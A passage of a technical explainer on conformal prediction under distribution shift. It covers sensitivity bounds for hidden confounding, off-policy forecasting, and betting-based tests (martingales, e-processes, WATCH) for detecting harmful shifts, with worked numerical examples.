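1 + (1/Γ) × (1 − e(x))/e(x) ≤ weight ≤ 1 + Γ × (1 − e(x))/e(x).

With Γ = 2, a mild patient's weight is between 5.5 and 19 instead of exactly 10. For predictions about the untreated, the 1 drops out of both limits, leaving 4.5 and 18.

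The analyst then uses the cautious threshold described earlier for uncertain weights, which gives every covered score its smallest possible weight and everything else its largest. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*, independently arrived at an equivalent method by joining all the intervals that the allowed weights could produce. (In their algorithm for individual effects, the odds in the weight limits are upside down. The limits here follow Jin and colleagues.)

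To see how much this widens the intervals, suppose everyone has the same propensity score and there is plenty of data. The table gives the share of calibration scores that the threshold must cover for a 90% guarantee.

| Γ | Everyone, e = 0.5 | Everyone, e = 0.1 | Only the untreated, any e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 94.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

When few people receive the treatment, most of the outcomes of interest are unobserved, so hidden confounding can do more damage.

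These levels are higher than necessary because the method lets every weight vary independently, although the true weights must average 1 over the calibration distribution. Jin and colleagues' second procedure uses this fact, which lowers the last column to 95% for Γ = 2, plus a margin for sampling error. It also gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that, with high probability, coverage reaches the target for the particular calibration set used. Yin and colleagues also narrow the intervals, by allowing only weights that make the treated group match the whole population on chosen functions of the inputs.

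In simulations, Jin and colleagues made the hidden confounding nearly as harmful as Γ allowed. Their intervals kept coverage for every Γ from 1 to 5, while intervals that ignored confounding lost it. Estimating the propensity score made little difference. An error in the limits can reduce coverage only where it is large enough to leave the true weight outside them. However, Yin and colleagues' bound on the worst-case coverage loss from a wrong propensity score grows in proportion to Γ.

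### How much confounding would explain the result away

Nobody can estimate Γ from the data, so Jin and colleagues increase Γ for each person until the interval for the effect includes zero, and report that value. A large Γ-value means that only strong hidden confounding could explain away the apparent effect.

They applied this to the treated students in the same mindset data. They calibrated on about 4,650 untreated students, then computed a 90% upper limit on how well each of about 2,250 treated students would have done without the programme. A student who did better than this limit counts as having benefited. The table gives the share of such students, averaged over ten random splits.

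| Γ | First procedure | Second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.60% | 20.46% |
| 2 | 6.80% | 9.65% |
| 3 | 3.54% | 6.95% |

About 2% of students had a Γ-value above 5 with the first procedure. When Jin and colleagues looked for harm instead of benefit, they found it for 3.58% of students at Γ = 1, and for about 1% or fewer at Γ = 2.

These shares overstate the evidence that students benefited. If the programme had no effect on anyone, about 10% of students would still exceed a 90% limit by chance. The guarantee is that, on average, at most 10% of all treated students are wrongly counted as having benefited. At Γ = 1, about half of the 19.60% could therefore be mistakes. At Γ = 2, the share is below 10%, so the guarantee does not rule out that all of them are mistakes. Jin and colleagues' simulations are more reassuring, because every unit they singled out had a positive effect. But selecting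 individuals for attention requires a guarantee about the selected group, which they leave to a separate paper.

Judging whether a Γ of 2 or 3 is plausible takes knowledge of the field. As a guide, Yin and colleagues suggest leaving out one of the recorded inputs and checking how much the odds of treatment change. In the hospital example, 60 of 200 patients received the drug, so the odds without knowing severity are 60/140 = 0.43. For a patient whose case is known to be mild, the odds are 0.11, which is lower by a factor of 3.9. A hidden variable as influential as severity would require a Γ of about 3.9. If severity is clearly the main reason for prescribing the drug, a smaller value may be enough.

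### Forecasting the results of a new decision rule

A hospital may want to predict outcomes under a new prescribing rule, not just under treatment for everyone. Off-policy prediction uses data collected under one decision rule, or policy, to forecast outcomes under another. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) covers separate decisions, each with an input, an action and an outcome. The policies may choose actions at random, and there may be any number of possible actions.

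Suppose the delivery company sends 80% of its orders by car and 20% by bicycle, and is considering an even split. For a certain kind of order, 10% of car deliveries and 30% of bicycle deliveries take over 40 minutes. The even split would raise the share of slow deliveries for these orders from 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

The orders are the same as before but the distribution of delivery times for a given order has changed, so this is a concept shift. Weights can correct it because the company knows where it comes from. The likelihood ratio now depends on the outcome y as well as the input x:

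w(x, y) = probability of y given x under the new policy ÷ probability of y given x under the old policy.

Slow deliveries get a weight of 0.20/0.14 = 1.43 and the others get 0.80/0.86 = 0.93. The threshold depends on the outcome being tested, as it did with the candidate wine grades, so Taufiq and colleagues test a grid of possible outcomes one by one. With the true weights, coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size if there is no hidden confounding and the old policy could produce every outcome that the new one can.

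In practice, the company needs a model of how likely each outcome is for each action, and it usually has to estimate the old policy too. It could use the model to forecast outcomes directly, without a conformal step. Taufiq and colleagues argue that the conformal intervals are less sensitive to errors in the model, because only the ratio of two of its estimates matters. Suppose the model overestimates the share of slow deliveries by half, at 15% by car and 45% by bicycle. A direct forecast then puts the share under the new policy at 30% instead of 20%. The weight for slow deliveries is still correct, at 0.30/0.21 = 1.43, and the weight for other deliveries is 0.89 instead of 0.93. By the bound on wrong weights, this error lowers coverage by less than 1 percentage point. Taufiq and colleagues report that the conformal intervals had more accurate coverage in their experiments than intervals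 from the model alone.

*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) instead selects past cases that look as if they came from the new policy. For each past order, the company draws an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, and keeps the order only if the draw matches the action it actually took. The ratios are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for cars and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for bicycles, so it draws "car" 20% of the time and "bicycle" 80%. It then keeps 0.8 × 20% = 16% of all orders as car deliveries and 0.2 × 80% = 16% as bicycle deliveries, which matches the new policy's even split. This method needs no model of the outcomes, but here it discards 68% of the data. If the share of orders kept varies with the input, the company also has to weight the inputs.

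### Why long sequences are so much harder

Many policies make a series of decisions, each affecting the next. For example, a doctor adjusts a dose every week, and a dispatcher's choice for one order determines which vehicles are free for the next. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) addresses this setting.

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Some of these factors describe how the world responds to each action, and they are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio. The remaining factors are the policies' own choices:

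weight of a sequence = the product, over all decisions, of (new probability of the action taken ÷ old probability of that action).

A sequence of ten orders has a weight of 2.5¹⁰, or over 9,500, if all went by bicycle, and 0.625¹⁰, or about 0.009, if all went by car. The table shows the consequences for 10,000 recorded sequences, assuming the company chooses each vehicle independently with the same probabilities as before.

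| Decisions per sequence | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Sequences kept by selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 98 | 1,074 | 34 |
| 10 | 9,537 | 115 | fewer than 1 |
| 20 | 91 million | about 1 | 0 |

This is the same problem as small shifts that add up across many inputs, and knowing both policies exactly does not solve it. Averaging the weights over all sequences that could have led to the same outcome, as Taufiq and colleagues do for single decisions, makes them less extreme, but it requires a model of how every step affects the next, and errors in that model can accumulate too.

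The company might also want a PAC guarantee, which *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) seeks for single decisions.

The forecast is much easier if the company considers a smaller change. If it raises the share of bicycles from 20% to 25% instead of 50%, the ratios are 1.25 for bicycles and 0.94 for cars. Even after 20 decisions, the effective sample size is about 73% of the actual sample size. The company could then collect data under the new policy and use them to forecast the next small change.

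## Handwritten digits and wine: tests that detect a shift as data arrive

Most of the methods so far are for users who already know or suspect that their data have shifted. A delivery company whose model has worked well for months first has to notice when it stops working well. Conformal prediction offers a test that the company can check after every delivery, for as long as it likes, with a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. By comparison, a standard test run every evening with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time would raise one about every 20 days on average.

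### The p-value of each new point

A conformal p-value measures how unusual a new point is among all the points so far. When the n-th point arrives with its true answer, the user computes its nonconformity score and then

pₙ = (number of scores above the new one + θ × number of scores equal to it) / n.

The n scores include the new one, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the 20th delivery has a larger error than all but one of the 19 before it, its p-value is (1 + θ)/20, which is between 0.05 and 0.10. Apart from the tie-breaking, the prediction set from the first section contains exactly the answers whose p-value is above α.

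If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of each other. The proof goes backwards in time:

1. Suppose we see the first n scores but not their order. As in the first section's proof, the latest is equally likely to have any rank, so pₙ is uniform.
2. Now we learn which one was the latest. The other n − 1 scores are still in random order, so pₙ₋₁ is uniform whatever pₙ was.
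3. The same argument applies to every earlier point.

The independence depends on adding each new point to the comparison set after testing it. With a single fixed calibration score, two new scores both exceed it with probability 1/3, because each of the three is equally likely to be the smallest. If the two comparisons were independent, the probability would be 1/4.

### Betting against exchangeability

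To combine the p-values, imagine a bettor who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that they are not uniform. Before each p-value arrives, she chooses a nonnegative function f that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. Her capital is then multiplied by f(p). Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, describe a family of such bets, εp^(ε−1), which increase her capital when many p-values are small. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5 × p^(−0.5), so she gains when p is below 0.25 and never loses more than half her capital on one p-value.

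| p-value | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 8.8 |
| 0.02 | 3.5 | 31 |

The capital is called a conformal test martingale. A martingale is a process that neither gains nor loses on average, and the capital behaves this way as long as the data are exchangeable.

By Ville's inequality, if the data are exchangeable, the probability that her capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Suppose she stops as soon as she has 20. The game is fair, so her average capital cannot exceed 1. If she reaches 20 with probability P, then 20P is at most 1, so P is at most 5%. A capital of 31 is therefore enough to reject exchangeability at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, which would require 100.

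The test can detect a shift quickly. If the company has plenty of past data and the standard deviation of its errors rises from 1 to 1.5, as in the first section, the bet above grows by about 23% per delivery in the long run and reaches 100 after about 22 deliveries. No bet on these p-values can grow much faster, because the highest possible growth rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the shift, 0.22, or about 25% per delivery.

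### Digits from zip codes

Fedorova and colleagues tested 9,298 images of handwritten digits that the US Postal Service had collected from zip codes. The first 7,291 are training images and the other 2,007 are test images, and researchers already knew that the two parts differ somewhat. Each image's score was its distance to the nearest image of the same digit, divided by its distance to the nearest image of a different digit.

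Since nobody knows the best ε in advance, one bettor split her capital evenly over all values from 0 to 1. A second, the plug-in bettor, estimated the distribution of the p-values so far and used that estimate as her next bet. Fedorova and colleagues prove that if the p-values settle into a stable distribution and the estimates converge to it, the plug-in bettor's long-run growth rate is at least as high as that of any fixed bet.

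They also tested 6,435 small patches of a satellite picture. The table gives the final capital.

| Data | Split over all ε | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, original order | 20 billion | 390 million |
| Digits, shuffled | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| Satellite patches, original order | 560 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| First 1,000 satellite patches | 0.013 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

By Ville's inequality, exchangeable data would produce a capital of 20 billion with a probability of at most 1 in 20 billion. On the shuffled digits, which are exchangeable, both bettors lost nearly all their capital.

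The choice of bet mattered a lot for the satellite data, whose p-values had a second peak away from zero, where the first bettor loses money. After 1,000 patches she had almost nothing left, while the plug-in bettor already had overwhelming evidence. Fedorova and colleagues point out that p-values can even cluster near 1, for example when images become less noisy over time and new ones look unusually typical.

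### From white wine to red

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) used these bets to decide when a model needs retraining. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched the stream of new data to red wines.

Their bettor divides her capital into three pots. She bets one on large p-values, multiplying it by 1 + (p − 0.5), bets another on small p-values, multiplying it by 1 − (p − 0.5), and does not bet the third. After each wine, she redistributes 1% of every pot equally among the three, so she can switch bets if the p-values shift from large to small or from small to large.

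The first experiment split 3,299 white wines into three parts. Each part in turn served as calibration data for a random forest trained on the other two, giving three bettors. When 1,599 red wines followed, all three bettors began to gain soon after the switch and reached a capital of around 10⁷⁰. When 1,599 other white wines followed instead, the bettors lost money. If the company retrains as soon as any bettor's capital reaches 100, the chance that it ever retrains without a shift is at most 3%.

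A second experiment measured the delay, the number of red wines before the alarm. Vovk and colleagues trained on 1,000 white wines, calibrated on another 1,000, and then introduced 1,000 red wines. They repeated this 1,000 times.

| Score | Model | Median delay | Middle half of the delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with its sign | Neural network | 55 | 44 to 72 |
| Error with its sign | Random forest | 70 | 56 to 87 |
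| Error with its sign | Support vector regression | 156 | 100 to 294 |
| Absolute error | Neural network | 88 | 62 to 143 |
| Absolute error | Random forest | 222 | 131 to 538 |
| Absolute error | Support vector regression | 720 | 300 to never |
| Distance to the nearest training wine | None | 29 | 26 to 32 |

Keeping the sign of the error made detection much faster. If a model starts to predict too high or too low, the signed errors all move in one direction, while the absolute errors change less. The best score for a prediction interval may therefore be a poor one for detecting a shift, and a company can use a different score for each.

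The fastest score measures only how unusual a wine's chemistry is and does not use the quality ratings. Its delay of 29 wines is close to the minimum for this bettor. After 1,000 white wines, her capital has typically shrunk to about 0.02, and it can grow by at most half with each wine, so she needs at least 22 more wines to reach 100.

### When the change comes late

The shrinking capital is a serious problem if the shift comes late. In simulations without a shift, the three-pot bettor typically lost about 0.4% of her capital per point, and after a million points the median capital was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. From there, she would have to multiply her capital by 10¹⁷²⁰ to get back to 1.

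Two standard procedures solve this by giving up the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM divides the current capital by its lowest past value and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches a threshold c. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is equivalent to starting a new bettor with a capital of 1 before every point and raising an alarm when the bettors' total capital reaches c. Without a shift, each bettor has 1 on average, so n bettors have an average total of n. A false alarm therefore takes at least c points on average.

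With a threshold of one million, the average time to a false alarm in simulations was 1.125 million points, but the times varied widely, and a quarter of the false alarms came within 320,000 points. Vovk and colleagues suggest that companies that need to plan their retraining follow a fixed schedule and retrain early only when there is strong evidence of a shift. The evidence is strong enough when two of the three bettors reach 100, or when two of the three CUSUM ratios reach 400,000. Over a million points, each rule has at most a 1.5% chance of a false alarm, so the total is at most 3%.

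A bettor can also react too slowly after a change. Each red wine joins the comparison set, so red wines gradually stop looking unusual and her capital stops growing. With absolute errors, this happened to one of the three random-forest bettors about 900 red wines after the switch.

The test detects any departure from exchangeability, including harmless ones such as a difference between morning and evening deliveries. Vovk and colleagues therefore recommend adding new points in shuffled batches of a reasonable size. For example, a company could shuffle each day's deliveries so that the test detects only changes between days. After an alarm, the company could also run the test backwards from the newest data to find how far back the data are still suitable for retraining.

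### Why the bettor must not see the data

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) prove in *Testing exchangeability* that, for coin tosses, a bettor who uses the full history can never make money if her bets have to be fair under exchangeability. This result gives a reason to bet only on p-values, even though that seems wasteful when the data themselves are available.

Suppose that, after some sequence of tosses, her next bet multiplies her capital by a for heads and by b for tails. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the average factor is pa + (1 − p)b, which must not exceed 1. This must hold for every p, because tosses of any one coin are exchangeable. Letting p approach 1 shows that a is at most 1, and letting p approach 0 shows the same for b. Her capital therefore can never grow, whatever the data.

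Ramdas and colleagues give a more general reason. A bet that is fair for every coin is still fair if someone swaps the coin after each toss, based on the tosses so far. Such swaps can produce any sequence of heads and tails, so the bettor could not profit from any alternative.

The p-values avoid this problem because they contain less information. Suppose the company's first two errors were 5.0 and 5.1 minutes. The chance that the third falls between them depends on the unknown distribution of errors, so no odds on that event are fair for every distribution. But if the bettor knows only that the second error was larger than the first, the third is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, for any continuous distribution. Coin tosses produce many ties, so the odds are known only because of the random θ.

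The drawback is that the capital is a fair game only for someone who sees nothing but the p-values. Ville's inequality still limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 100, but a user who looks at the raw data to decide when to stop can end up with more than 1 on average, even without a shift.

### E-processes as an alternative

An e-process is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 under exchangeability whenever the user stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the raw data. It doesn't have to be a fair game at every step, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it. If the user raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is again at most 1%.

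Ramdas and colleagues construct one for coin tosses by dividing two likelihoods:

probability of the data under the alternative ÷ highest probability of the data under any single coin.

Suppose the alternative is that heads and tails strictly alternate, starting with tails. After six such tosses, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1/64, the sequence's probability under a fair coin, which fits it best. The ratio is therefore 64, and it passes 100 at the seventh toss. The test is valid because the denominator is at least as large as the probability under the true coin, so the ratio never exceeds the capital of someone who knew the true coin and bet fairly against it.

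A more useful test averages the numerator over all first-order Markov chains, in which the chance of heads depends on the previous toss. It strongly rejected exchangeability on 4,404 days of rainfall records from North London, where it rained on 59% of days. The test also works in some cases it was not designed for. In a simulation where the chance of heads rose from 10% to 40% after 5,000 tosses, the e-process exceeded 10²⁰ by toss 10,000. If the tosses had continued at 40%, the evidence against exchangeability would eventually have weakened.

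This test could also detect clustered misses in a company's prediction intervals, because hits and misses form a binary sequence. With the strongly dependent delivery errors from the time-series section, the intervals miss on 10% of trips, but they miss on both trips in 6% of consecutive pairs. The e-process would then grow by about 10% per trip in the long run, according to Ramdas and colleagues' formula, even though average coverage is on target.

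However, the user has to specify what kind of departure to look for. The first-order test does not detect a problem with a sequence that repeats two heads and two tails forever, because heads follows heads exactly half the time. Conformal p-values are easier to apply to images or wines, since they need only a score, not a probability model of the data. No method can detect every departure, because if only the first toss comes from a different coin, there is never enough evidence to detect the difference.

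### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Like the detectors that fired on all eight supply-chain tasks, these tests can all raise an alarm at a shift that doesn't reduce coverage. For example, if the delivery company's errors shrink by 20%, its coverage rises to 96%, but a plug-in bettor would still eventually raise an alarm.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a warning system should ignore such benign shifts. Their method monitors the model's risk (its average loss) and raises an alarm only when the risk has risen significantly. It also allows continuous monitoring without increasing the false-alarm rate.

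For example, a bet on 90% prediction intervals could multiply the capital by 2.8 each time an interval misses the answer and by 0.8 each time it covers it. If 10% of the intervals miss, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If fewer miss, the capital shrinks on average, so an improvement in coverage is unlikely to cause an alarm.

This bet is slower than the bet on p-values because it treats a narrow miss and an enormous one alike. When the errors become 50% larger, 27% of intervals miss, and the capital takes about 40 deliveries to reach 100, compared with 22 for the bet on p-values. Smaller increases in the miss rate take longer to detect, and at a miss rate of 20% the same bet needs about 170 deliveries. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes the same pattern for a general method, whose expected delay falls as the increase in loss grows.

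*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the average risk since deployment, an average that responds slowly to a late change. If a model misses 10% of the time for 1,000 deliveries and 30% after that, its average miss rate takes about another 333 deliveries to reach 15%.

### Adapting to mild shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines the betting approach with weighted conformal prediction. Its example is a model that predicts the risk of sepsis. If a hospital begins to see more young adults, who are well represented in the training data, weights can correct for this covariate shift and no alarm is necessary. A new microbe that makes children much sicker is a concept shift, which should trigger an alarm.

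The weighted p-value replaces the count of larger scores with their total share of the weight. For example, a new long trip could follow the nine delivery trips from the airfoil section and have an error of 8.5 minutes. One earlier trip has a larger error, so the ordinary p-value is between 0.1 and 0.2. The weights account for long trips having become more common, which makes a large error less surprising. They give that earlier trip and the new one a share of 16.7% each, so the weighted p-value is between 0.17 and 0.33.

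WATCH runs two bettors at once:

1. The first bets on ordinary p-values based on prediction errors. The second bets only on whether the inputs have become unusual.
2. When the second bettor's capital passes a threshold, a classifier starts to estimate likelihood ratios, and the first bettor switches to weighted p-values. The prediction intervals use the same weights.
3. If the first bettor still makes enough money, WATCH raises an alarm. If the second bettor has also detected a change, the diagnosis is a covariate shift too extreme to correct. If not, it is a concept shift.

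Prinster and colleagues tested this on a survey of medical spending, with a covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 new points. Coverage stayed at or above the 90% target even without weights, but the ordinary test raised an alarm. WATCH did not, and its intervals became narrower. On small photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised an alarm only under the most severe of three changes, while the ordinary test raised one even under the mildest.

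They also compared its speed with Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking under harmful concept shifts. The table gives the average number of points before an alarm over 200 runs. In the first pair of columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. In the second pair, false alarms are at least 20,000 points apart on average.

| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Risk tracking, 1% limit | WATCH, 20,000 points | Risk tracking, 20,000 points |
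|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as risk tracking under the strict limit, but under the looser one it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. Risk tracking also needs extra held-out data. The ordinary conformal test was as fast as WATCH here, so the weights help by reducing unnecessary alarms rather than by speeding up detection.

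WATCH can classify a shift as harmful even when coverage has not fallen. Its bettor can profit from large p-values as well as small ones, so a new road that made every delivery more predictable could set off an alarm for concept shift. The diagnosis can also be wrong when two shifts coincide. If the company expands into the suburbs in the same week that a bridge closes, both bettors may detect a change, and WATCH would attribute it to the expansion.

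The limit on false alarms assumes the estimated weights are exactly right, and Prinster and colleagues leave the effect of approximate weights to future work. To save computation, WATCH stops adding points to the calibration data once it starts weighting. The later p-values then share a fixed comparison set, so they are not quite independent. This should matter little while the calibration points far outnumber the new ones.

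Early versions of the paper claimed that weighted p-values are independent for any joint distribution, but a counterexample with three observations disproves this. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while reviewing the theory with Claude Opus 5, an AI model. The corrected theorem requires that each new point not depend on the order of the earlier values, though it may depend on the values themselves. Covariate shift with known weights meets this condition. The corrected version still leaves monitoring in real settings such as healthcare to future work.
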